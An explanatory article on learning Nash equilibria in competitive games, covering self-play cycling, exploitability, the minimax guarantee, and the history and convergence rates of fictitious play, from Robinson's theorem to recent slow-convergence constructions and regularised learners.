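# Fictitious self-play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles: learning Nash equilibria from populations of past policies

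## Why self-play can cycle and what an equilibrium guarantees

Fictitious self-play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles are algorithms for learning to play competitive games. Ordinary self-play trains an agent against the latest version of itself. These algorithms also keep the earlier versions, and train each new policy against a mixture of them. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. The oldest of these methods, fictitious play, dates from 1951. Over the past decade or so, researchers have combined it and its relatives with neural networks to play poker, Stratego and the video game StarCraft II.

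### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for everything the player may observe in a game. "Always rock" is a policy for rock-paper-scissors, and so is "each action with probability 1/3". A mixture is a probability distribution over policies. The player draws one policy from it at the start of each game and follows that policy until the game ends.

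Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The winner scores 1, the loser scores −1, and both score 0 in a tie. A best response is a policy that scores as high as possible against a fixed opponent, so paper is the best response to "always rock". A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies or mixtures, each a best response to the other. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Every action scores zero on average against that mixture, so neither player gains by switching.

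The game also has imperfect information, though very little. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) recast it as a turn-based game in *OpenSpiel*, the manual of a widely used software library for games research. One player writes an action on paper and lays it face down, then the other does the same. The second player therefore cannot tell which of three situations they are in. A player's information state is everything the player has seen and done so far, and the player's choice can depend only on that. In poker, unlike chess, the information state does not determine the full state of the game, because the opponent's cards are hidden.

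A three-card poker game shows how this works with more than one move. In Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, two players each get one card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each put in one unit. They take turns betting one more unit or passing. Two bets or two passes in a row end the hand, and the higher card wins. A player who passes after a bet folds and loses the unit they put in at the start. A first player holding the 2 knows that the opponent has the 1 or the 3, and must make one decision for both cases.

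### Answering only the latest policy

The simplest self-play scheme is iterated best response. *InnateCoder* (2025) describes it as starting from an arbitrary policy, computing an approximate best response to it, then a best response to that one, and so on until the computing budget runs out, when it returns the last policy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy is "always rock", the next is "always paper", then "always scissors", then "always rock" again. Each policy always beats the previous one and always loses to the next, so more training only changes which of the three is returned.

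Best responses also cycle in Kuhn's poker. Suppose the first player always opens with a pass, and the second player then always bets the 3 and never bets the 2. The second player must still decide whether to bluff by betting the 1, and the first player must decide whether to call a bet when holding the 2. If the second player never bluffs, the first should fold the 2. If the first player always folds the 2, the second should always bluff. If the second player always bluffs, the first should always call with the 2. The second player should then stop bluffing, which restarts the cycle.

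The equilibrium lies between these extremes. If the second player bluffs with probability $b$, a first player who holds the 2 and faces a bet is up against the 3 with weight 1 and the 1 with weight $b$. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3, for an average of $(2b-2)/(1+b)$. The two choices are equally good when $b = 1/3$, which is the bluffing rate Kuhn derived. At that rate, the first player gains nothing by calling more or less often.

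*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces self-play's success in chess and Go to an unstated assumption that an agent which beats its predecessor also beats everything the predecessor beat. This property, called transitivity, holds if a single rating per agent, like a chess player's Elo score, predicts who wins. The paper proves that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and notes that few games are purely one or the other. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part, but on the cyclic part, improving against one opponent means getting worse against another.

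### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Winning against the previous version is clearly a poor measure of progress. A better one asks how much a perfectly prepared opponent could win. Write $u(x,y)$ for the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses $x$ and the second uses $y$. The duality gap of the pair is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y) = \max_{x'} u(x',y) - \min_{y'} u(x,y').$$

The gap adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Exploitability is half of it:

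$$\mathrm{Exploitability}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Gap}(x,y).$$

Suppose both players play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this mixture, paper wins 1/2 of the games and loses 1/4, so it earns 1/4 on average. Rock earns 0 and scissors −1/4, so paper is the best response. Either player could gain 1/4 by switching to it, which makes the gap 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

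| Policy used by both players | Best response | Its average payoff | Duality gap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4 | Paper | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 each | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exploitability of 1 is the worst possible score in this game, and every policy that iterated best response produces has it.

Papers define "exploitability" differently. Lanctot and colleagues call the sum of the two players' gains NashConv and use "exploitability" for half of it. *Student of Games* (2021) also halves the sum, but *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) and the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) use "exploitability" for the full sum. "Always rock" scores 1 under the halved definition and 2 under the full one. Some poker results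 are in milliblinds per hand, or thousandths of a standard forced bet, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) notes. Theorists often prefer the larger of the two players' gains to the sum. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε. Its halved exploitability is then at most ε, but a halved exploitability of ε only ensures that neither player can gain more than 2ε.

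Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in large games, because an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about $10^{160}$ decision points. Researchers instead train an approximate best response, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a low figure may mean either that the policy is sound or that the trained opponent is weak.

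### The minimax guarantee

What makes equilibria worth the trouble in two-player zero-sum games is the minimax theorem. It says that there is a single number $v$, the value of the game, with

$$v = \max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over all mixtures. The first player can secure at least $v$ against anyone, and the second can hold anyone to $v$.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the highest possible worst-case payoff. Let $(x^*,y^*)$ be an equilibrium, and let $u$ be the first player's payoff. The second player cannot gain by leaving $y^*$, and the second player's gain is the first player's loss, so $u(x^*,y) \ge u(x^*,y^*)$ for every $y$. Playing $x^*$ therefore guarantees the first player at least $u(x^*,y^*)$. No other policy guarantees more, because the first player cannot gain by leaving $x^*$ when the second player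 uses $y^*$.

Kuhn's game has value −1/18, so a first player at equilibrium loses at most 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, and a second player at equilibrium wins at least that much. If the players swap seats after each hand, the advantage cancels and an equilibrium player cannot lose in expectation, though individual hands go either way. The guarantee weakens gradually as a strategy moves away from equilibrium. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) interprets exploitability as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who takes each seat half the time. An agent with exploitability 0.01 therefore loses at most 0.01 per game on average when it plays both seats equally often.

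Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are also interchangeable. Kuhn found a family of equilibrium policies for the first player and only one for the second, and every policy in the family forms an equilibrium with the second player's policy. Two players can therefore compute their policies separately, without agreeing on which equilibrium to play.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An equilibrium does not guarantee the largest win against a weak opponent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row. The equal mixture still only breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every game. Equilibrium play also gives up winnings in Kuhn's poker, though less. If the first player always opens with a pass, folds the 1 to a bet, and calls with anything higher, they call too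 often with the 2. The second player's equilibrium policy wins an average of 1/18 per hand against them, the same as against a perfect opponent. A second player who never bluffed would win 1/6.

An equilibrium player does gain from some mistakes without adapting to them. Suppose the first player follows an equilibrium strategy that always opens with a pass, except that they call a bet when holding the 1. In the one deal in six that gives them the 1 and the opponent the 3, the call increases their loss from 1 to 2. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, argued that opponents in complex games make enough errors for an equilibrium to win in practice. They also warned that a player who shifts to exploit a weakness generally becomes exploitable, because the opponent may change too.

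With three or more players, the guarantee fails. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players can space themselves evenly in infinitely many ways, and each is an equilibrium. If each player computes a different equilibrium, they will probably end up unevenly spaced, even though each followed an exact equilibrium policy.

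The same problem can arise between two players whose interests are not opposed. Two drivers are at equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if each follows a different equilibrium. Equilibria are also harder to find outside two-player zero-sum games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that computing one takes polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games but is PPAD-hard beyond them, which in effect rules out a fast general algorithm unless a widely held conjecture is wrong. Equilibrium-style methods can still work well in these harder games. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker using an algorithm that is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

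### Average policy and last iterate

A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies. Two natural choices for its output are the last iterate, which is the most recent policy, and the average policy, which picks one of the policies so far with equal probability at the start of each game.

After $t$ rounds of iterated best response in rock-paper-scissors, the last iterate has exploitability 1, however large $t$ is. The average of all $t$ iterates plays the three actions almost equally often, and its exploitability is at most $1/t$.

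That success is partly luck, however. Suppose rock beating scissors is worth 2. The best responses don't change, so the procedure follows the same cycle and the average still approaches 1/3 for each action. But the equilibrium is now rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4, and "always rock" earns 1/3 against the average, so exploitability stays close to 1/3 however long the run. Averaging the policies is not enough if each new one is a best response only to the latest. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average itself, and the average does converge. Its individual choices still keep cycling in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with ever longer runs of the same action, as *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) shows.

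Many convergence theorems in this field are about averages because averaging gives an approximate equilibrium even when the individual policies never settle, as Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*. Last-iterate convergence, in which the current policies themselves approach an equilibrium, is more delicate. In one small game they analyse, a learning rule converges to an equilibrium if the players update in turn, but its duality gap stays away from zero if they update simultaneously.

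Averaging policies is simple when they are stored as tables of probabilities. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) explains why averaging is awkward for neural networks, which store a policy indirectly in their weights. Averaging the weights of two networks does not, in general, average their behaviour. One has to keep the old networks and sample from them, or train another network to imitate the average policy.

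### Why hidden information makes cycles harder to escape

Schmid (2021) observes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that perfect-information games always have a deterministic optimal policy, while games with imperfect information often require randomising. A chess program that produces one deterministic policy after another could, at least in principle, reach one that needs no further change, but rock-paper-scissors has no such deterministic policy.

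Iterated best response can miss a deterministic equilibrium even when one exists. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that tied with everything, always playing it would be an equilibrium policy. But iterated best response starting from "always rock" would never choose it, because at each step the action that beats the current policy earns 1 and the new action earns 0. Letting the agent randomise does not solve the problem by itself. Rudolph and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities a little at a time, generally cycle or diverge in naive self-play.

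Hidden information creates a deeper difficulty because it removes the fixed values that a learner could otherwise rely on. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the face-down version of rock-paper-scissors. If the second player uses the equal mixture, rock looks worth zero to the first player, the same as paper and scissors, so "always rock" seems as good as any other strategy. Once the first player settles on it, the second can switch to paper, and rock is worth −1. The value of rock therefore depends on how often the first player chooses it, whereas the value of a chess position under best play does not depend on how often the player would have steered towards it.

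## Fictitious play and its rate of convergence, 1951 to 2026

George Brown proposed fictitious play in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published it in 1951. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. Brown intended it as a way to solve zero-sum games and, through them, linear programs.

### Brown's rule and Robinson's theorem

Take a game with finitely many actions, and let $A$ be the table of payoffs to the first player, with a row for each of their actions and a column for each of the second player's. After $t$ rounds, let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the lists of how often each player has chosen each action. In the next round the players choose

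$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i (A y_t)_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j (A^{\top} x_t)_j,$$

and add one to the matching counts. The number $(A y_t)_i$ is the total payoff that action $i$ would have earned against everything the opponent has played so far. Call it the action's score. The first player picks the action with the highest score, and the second picks the action that would have cost them least. All scores start at zero, so the first choice is arbitrary. There is no step size to tune, and each player only has to store one number per action.

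The output is the pair of average policies, $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$. Their duality gap comes straight from the scores:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_t = \frac{1}{t}\Big(\max_i (A y_t)_i - \min_j (A^{\top} x_t)_j\Big).$$

Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013) note in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the players in Brown's original version updated in turn. Almost all later work has them update at the same time, as here.

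In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that, with exact best responses, the gap tends to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whatever the first actions and however the players break ties. Her proof uses induction on the number of actions to show that the unscaled gap, which is the gap multiplied by $t$, grows more slowly than $t$. She divides the run into blocks of $L$ rounds. If every action of both players is a best response at least once during a block, then no action's score can be far below the best when the block ends, because scores change by a bounded amount per round. The unscaled gap is then at most a constant times $L$, however late in the run the block comes.

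Suppose that some action is never a best response during a block. The players are then in effect playing a smaller game without that action. The theorem already holds for smaller games, so if $L$ is large enough, the unscaled gap grows by at most $\varepsilon L$ over the block. Adding up the blocks bounds the unscaled gap by a constant times $L$, plus $\varepsilon t$. Dividing by $t$ gives a bound that falls to $\varepsilon$ as $t$ grows, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

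The same induction yields a rate, which Shapiro published in 1958. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the gap is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. Brandt and colleagues point out that this leaves out a further factor of $2^{m+n}$ times the largest payoff. With ten actions each, the bound shrinks as $t^{-1/18}$, so halving it takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Such a weak guarantee is of little practical use, so researchers have since asked whether fictitious play really is that slow.

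### Rock-paper-scissors round by round

Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, both starting with rock and breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Their choices then match in every round.

| After round | Latest run | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Duality gap of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock, once | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | paper, 3 times | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
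| 9 | scissors, 5 times | 2 | −4 | 2 | 4/9 |
| 16 | rock, 7 times | 2 | 3 | −5 | 3/8 |

The runs keep lengthening by two. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* gives the counts exactly. After $t = 9k^2$ rounds, the players have chosen rock, paper and scissors

$$(3k^2 - 2k,\; 3k^2,\; 3k^2 + 2k)$$

times, and the scores are $(2k, -4k, 2k)$. By symmetry the gap is twice the top score divided by $t$, so

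$$\mathrm{Gap}_t = \frac{4k}{9k^2} = \frac{4}{3\sqrt{t}}.$$

For $k = 1$, the counts after 9 rounds are 1, 3 and 5, and the gap is 4/9, or about 0.44. For $k = 10$, the counts after 900 rounds are 280, 300 and 320, and the gap is about 0.044, a tenth as large after a hundred times as many rounds.

Each individual choice is still as exploitable as under iterated best response. In round 900 both players choose scissors for the 59th time in a row, and an opponent who chose rock would have won all 59 rounds. Only the average strategy is therefore worth keeping.

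The square root comes from how often the players switch actions. When both choose the same action, it earns nothing against itself, so its score doesn't change while the others do. The top score can therefore rise only around a switch. The first $r$ runs take $r^2$ rounds, so there are about $\sqrt{t}$ switches by round $t$, and each raises the top score by at most 1. Fictitious play can be slower than this only in a game where the top score grows faster than $\sqrt{t}$.

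### Karlin's conjecture and the role of ties

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that under fictitious play the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game, with a constant that may depend on the game. No faster rate could hold in general, because the gap can shrink this slowly even in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if they match. The conjecture was plausible because close relatives of fictitious play achieve $t^{-1/2}$, simulations usually showed that rate, and Harris proved in 1998 that a continuous-time version converges at the faster rate $1/t$.

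The first counterexample came 55 years later, in Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). It uses a simple game in which each player picks one of $n$ numbers, and the first player wins 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. The first player's best response is the number the second has picked most often, and the second player's is the number the first has picked least often. Ties are common, and Brown's rule doesn't specify how to break them. If they are broken in a way that slows the process, the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/n}$.

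Their construction nests slow runs inside one another. In the three-number game, each repetition begins when the first player has picked all three numbers equally often. The first player then repeats number 3 while the second picks numbers 1 and 2 until their own three counts are equal. Both players can now restrict themselves to numbers 1 and 2, and they copy a slow run of the two-number game until the first player's three counts are equal again. Each repetition adds the unscaled gap of the inner run to that of the outer one. Nesting this inside a four-number game gives $t^{-1/4}$, and so on.

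Every choice in this run is a best response, but ties are broken differently from round to round solely to slow convergence. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguished a strong version of Karlin's conjecture, which allows any tie-breaking and which they had refuted, from a weak version, in which players break ties by a fixed order or at random. Their simulations with random tie-breaking, on this game and on games with random payoffs, still suggested a rate of $t^{-1/2}$.

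For a while the weak conjecture looked true. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved the $t^{-1/2}$ rate for every game with positive payoffs on the diagonal of the table and zeros elsewhere, provided each player breaks ties in a fixed order. These games include the matching game that Daskalakis and Pan had used. Play falls into pairs of phases. The unscaled gap grows by at most a constant over each pair, and each pair lasts at least as many rounds as the unscaled gap at its start. An unscaled gap of $g$ therefore takes on the order of $1 + 2 + \dots + g$, or about $g^2$, rounds to build up.

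Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, added a second class, a generalised rock-paper-scissors. Its $n$ actions form a ring in which each action beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and the stakes may differ from pair to pair. The rate holds for these games under any tie-breaking rule, including an adversarial one, as long as both players start from the same mixed strategy and make the same choices.

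### Slow games without ties

Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) refuted the weak conjecture too. It constructs a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap still shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

Nine of the actions form three blocks, and inside each block the three actions play ordinary rock-paper-scissors against one another. The payoff table for the nine actions is

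$$M = \begin{pmatrix} R & B & -B \\ -B & R & B \\ B & -B & R \end{pmatrix},$$

where $R$ is the rock-paper-scissors table and $B$ is a three-by-three table of small negative numbers, none larger than 1/12 in size. While the players choose actions in block 1, every round raises all the scores in block 2 and lowers all those in block 3. Eventually block 2 overtakes, and both players move there. Play in block 2 then raises block 3, and play in block 3 raises block 1.

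Rock-paper-scissors on its own slows down as the runs lengthen, so the top score climbs less and less per round. The coupling between the blocks undoes this. By the time play returns to a block, the other two have shifted that block's scores so that it resumes from a position ordinary rock-paper-scissors would have reached much earlier, when the runs were shorter. To leading order, the $k$-th phase reproduces rounds $36k^2$ to $144k^2$ of the ordinary game, and over those rounds the top score climbs by about $4k$. After $k$ phases the players have completed about $36k^3$ rounds and the top score is about $2k^2$. The gap is then

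$$\frac{2 \cdot 2k^2}{36k^3} = \frac{1}{9k},$$

which shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$. Wang found the entries of $B$ by brute-force search. Both players use the tenth action only in the first round, to give the other nine the right starting scores.

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) showed that fictitious play can converge even more slowly than the $t^{-1/3}$ rate of the earlier example. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, it constructs a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the gap stays within constant factors of $t^{-1/k}$. Both players must start with a particular action, after which every best response is unique.

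| $k$ | Actions per player | Rate of the gap | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times as many |

The family starts from rock-paper-scissors and grows by repeating one step. Repeating Wang's approach, which uses three copies of a smaller game, would make the number of actions grow very quickly. The new construction keeps a single copy of the smaller game and adds $2k+3$ actions. One of them ends a stretch of play in the smaller game. The others, in two groups of $k+1$, then restore the smaller game's relative scores so that another stretch can begin with a higher top score. In phase $q$ of the game of order $k$, the top score is of order $q^{k-1}$ and the elapsed time $t$ is of order $q^k$, so the gap is of order $1/q$,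 or $t^{-1/k}$.

The three researchers used ChatGPT and Gemini to help develop the games and proofs. The proof assistant Lean has checked the recursive construction. They also found a separate seven-action game with the $t^{-1/3}$ rate, which has three fewer actions than Wang's.

No single polynomial rate therefore holds for all zero-sum games. For any exponent $\gamma > 0$, the game with $k > 1/\gamma$ converges more slowly than $t^{-\gamma}$, even if the constant may depend on the game. This is compatible with Robinson's theorem, which gives each game a polynomial rate, because her exponent also gets worse as games grow.

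The gap between the bounds remains large. With 20 actions per player, fictitious play slows to $t^{-1/4}$ on the new family of games, while the Robinson–Shapiro bound guarantees only $t^{-1/38}$. As the number of actions $n$ grows, the exponent shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the family and like $1/n$ for the upper bound. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which is right under fixed tie-breaking, and which features of a game ensure Karlin's rate.

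All these slow games were specially constructed, so we should not expect fictitious play to be as slow in a typical game. In experiments on random payoff tables, it still converges at a rate of roughly $t^{-1/2}$, though nobody has proved this rate for such games.

### Near equilibrium without settling

The duality gap can also be small when the players have never chosen an equilibrium action. Brandt and colleagues give a three-action game in which action 2 beats action 1 for a stake of 1, and action 3 beats both for a tiny stake $\varepsilon$. In the only equilibrium, both players choose action 3. Suppose both start with action 1. Action 2 then has a score of 1 and action 3 a score of $\varepsilon$, so both players switch to action 2. Action 2 earns nothing against itself, while action 3 gains $\varepsilon$ per round, so action 3 needs about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds to catch up. With $\varepsilon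 = 2^{-20}$, the players go more than a million rounds without choosing action 3.

Yet the top score is 1 throughout, so the gap is $2/t$, which shrinks faster than Karlin's rate. The average mixture is far from the equilibrium, but its payoff is close to the equilibrium payoff because an opponent who exploits it wins only $\varepsilon$ each time. The mixture's slow convergence therefore does not matter to someone who wants a policy that is hard to beat.

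If a game has many equilibria, the average may also wander among them for ever. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that the first player's average policy never settles on a single mixture, under any tie-breaking rule, if four conditions hold:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action or mixture against everything the opponent can do.
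- The first player's equilibrium mixtures have positive measure among all mixtures. With two actions they must fill an interval, and with three actions a region with area.
- Every one of those equilibrium mixtures gives every action positive probability.
- The first player's average starts outside the equilibrium set, as it does when there is no earlier history.

The title is broader than the theorem. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is a single point, and the average does converge to it. The smallest example has two rows and three columns:

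$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1/4 \\ 0 & 1 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/4 by choosing the top row with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. While the top row's share of the first player's past choices lies strictly inside that range, the second player's best response is the third column, which gives both rows the same payoff. The difference between the two rows' scores then stays fixed, so the first player repeats whichever row is ahead until the share leaves the range. Outside the range, the second player uses another column, which eventually puts the other row ahead and sends the share back. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, the share kept swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4. The proof uses a separate counting argument to rule out convergence to a point on the boundary of the equilibrium set.

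This is consistent with Robinson's theorem, because every mixture in the range is an equilibrium policy and the gap still tends to zero. However, waiting for the average to stop moving is an unreliable way to decide when to stop. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous random distribution, the equilibrium is unique with probability 1 and Moon's theorem does not apply. Games with whole-number payoffs, such as wins and losses, are more likely to meet its conditions. Moon suspects that these conditions are stronger than necessary, at least for some starting points.

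### Choosing the step size

Fictitious play gives the newest best response a weight of $1/(t+1)$ in the average. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight that minimizes the duality gap. A purely greedy version can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best weight for paper is 2/3. Paper and scissors are then equally good against the resulting mixture of 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, adding more weight to it doesn't reduce the gap, so the algorithm stays where it is. When Markakis and Santorinaios ran it, rounding errors happened to push it past such points.

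Their "almost greedy" fictitious play applies that push deliberately by keeping the weight at or above a small number $\delta$. They prove that the gap after $T$ steps is of order $1/(\kappa T)$, down to a floor of order $\sqrt{\delta/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ depends on the game. This rate applies to the algorithm's current mixture, which is no longer a plain average of past choices.

The weak point of the proof is $\kappa$, which the researchers could not bound. They define it as the largest ratio of the best action's lead over the next best to the duality gap, but their proof requires this ratio to stay above $\kappa$ at every step. When the top two actions are nearly tied, the ratio can be almost zero even far from equilibrium, so the proof would need to show that the algorithm avoids such points. Without such an argument, the experiments support the $1/T$ rate better than the theorem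 does.

In experiments on random games with 50 and 500 actions per player, the gap fell roughly as $n/T$, where $n$ is the number of actions. Each step takes more computation than in ordinary fictitious play, because the algorithm has to search for the best weight. Even so, on a random 50-action game it reached a gap of $10^{-4}$ in a little over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. The search requires computing the true duality gap at many points along a line, so the method suits games small enough to write out as a table.

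### Follow the leader, and why regularisation helps

A different way to get a reliable rate is to change how the players respond. In the theory of online learning, a learner repeatedly chooses a policy and then finds out how well each action would have done. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is the difference between what the best single policy would have earned in hindsight and what the learner did earn. If the players use $p_t$ and $q_t$ in round $t$, their regrets are

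$$\mathrm{Reg}_1 = \max_p \sum_{t=1}^T u(p, q_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T u(p_t, q_t), \qquad \mathrm{Reg}_2 = \sum_{t=1}^T u(p_t, q_t) - \min_q \sum_{t=1}^T u(p_t, q).$$

When one adds the two, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. What remains is exactly $T$ times the duality gap of the average policies:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar p, \bar q) = \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_1 + \mathrm{Reg}_2}{T}.$$

So if both regrets grow more slowly than $T$, the averages approach an equilibrium. If they grow like $\sqrt{T}$, the gap shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$.

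In fictitious play, both players use a rule called follow-the-leader, which always picks the action with the highest score so far. This rule can lose every round against an arbitrary opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the rule can predict and beat each choice, so the follower loses $T$ points over $T$ rounds. The scores of rock, paper and scissors against any action sum to zero, so at least one of them, played every round, would have broken even or better. The follower's regret is therefore at least $T$.

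When two followers play each other, neither picks its moves to increase the other's regret, and by Robinson's theorem the sum of their regrets grows more slowly than $T$. But followers have no useful general regret bound, so Abernethy and colleagues had to analyse the sequence of play itself.

Follow-the-regularised-leader softens the choice. If $s_t$ is the list of scores after $t$ rounds, the next policy is

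$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_p \Big\{ \langle p, s_t \rangle - \tfrac{1}{\eta} R(p) \Big\}.$$

The function $R$ penalises extreme policies, and a larger $\eta$ weakens the penalty. As $\eta$ tends to infinity, the rule reduces to follow-the-leader. If $R$ is the negative entropy, the rule is multiplicative weights, which gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\eta s_i}$. When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in score can make follow-the-leader switch from one to the other. The regularised rule changes its probabilities only slightly, so an opponent gains little by repeatedly changing which action leads.

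The standard bound, which Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, restate, makes the trade-off explicit. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and $R$ varies by at most $\rho$, then against any opponent whatever,

$$\mathrm{Reg} \le \frac{\rho}{\eta} + \eta T.$$

The $\rho/\eta$ term is large when a player responds too timidly, and the $\eta T$ term is large when the player responds too abruptly. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\rho/T}$ makes the two terms equal, with a sum of $2\sqrt{\rho T}$. If both players do this, the duality gap of their averages is at most $4\sqrt{\rho/T}$ in every zero-sum game, with no conditions on ties. For multiplicative weights with $n$ actions, $\rho = \ln n$. In the 76-action game where fictitious play converges at the slow rate of $t^{-1/8}$, this guarantees a gap below 0.009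 after a million rounds, with payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A step size that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ gives the same order of bound without fixing $T$ in advance. Adding random noise to the scores and then following the leader also does this, and each choice is still a single action.

Regularisation is sufficient for a good rate but not always necessary. In *Optimism Without Regularization*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) studied optimistic fictitious play, in which each player counts the latest round twice when computing scores, as a guess about the next one. In games with two actions per player and a single, fully mixed equilibrium, the total regret stays below a constant, so the gap shrinks as $1/t$. In their experiments with 15 actions per player, the regret also stayed flat, while that of ordinary fictitious play grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. There is still no proof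 for larger games. Alternating fictitious play, in which the players update in turn, does not give the same improvement. In matching pennies, its regret still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ from nearly all starting points.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, even the players' average strategies can fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors. In one version, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 0, while a tie gives both players 0. The players still disagree about who should win, but both want to avoid ties. Brandt and colleagues quote Shapley as arguing that a game "must contain elements of both coordination and competition" for fictitious play to fail.

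Suppose play starts with rock against paper. The player who chose rock switches to scissors and starts winning, then the other player switches to rock, and so on through all six pairings that have a winner. In the zero-sum game, each run of a single pairing is only two rounds longer than the one before, so any one run becomes a negligible share of the total. In Shapley's game, the runs grow by a roughly constant factor, so the latest run is always a sizeable share of all play so far, and the averages circle the equilibrium of 1/3 on each action without approaching it.

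Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in every potential game. A potential game has a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. The simplest case is pure coordination, where all players receive the same payoff and $\Phi$ is that payoff. Every potential game has an equilibrium in single actions, and players will reach one if they take turns making any switch that improves their own payoff.

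Fictitious play can nevertheless be extremely slow in potential games. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, Panageas, Patris and colleagues constructed a two-player game with identical payoffs in which the positive entries form a spiral. In their six-by-six example, the entries rise from 1 in a corner of the table to 11 at the centre, and everything off the spiral is zero. The centre is the only pure Nash equilibrium. Starting from the corner, the players must pass through every entry of the spiral in order. When they reach a new entry, the action that leads to the next one has a score of zero, while the current action already has a large score. The new action gains only slightly more per round, so each stage takes far longer than the one before. With $n$ actions per player and any tie-breaking rule, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as $4^n\,((n/2-2)!)^4$,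 which is about $3 \times 10^{30}$ for $n = 20$.

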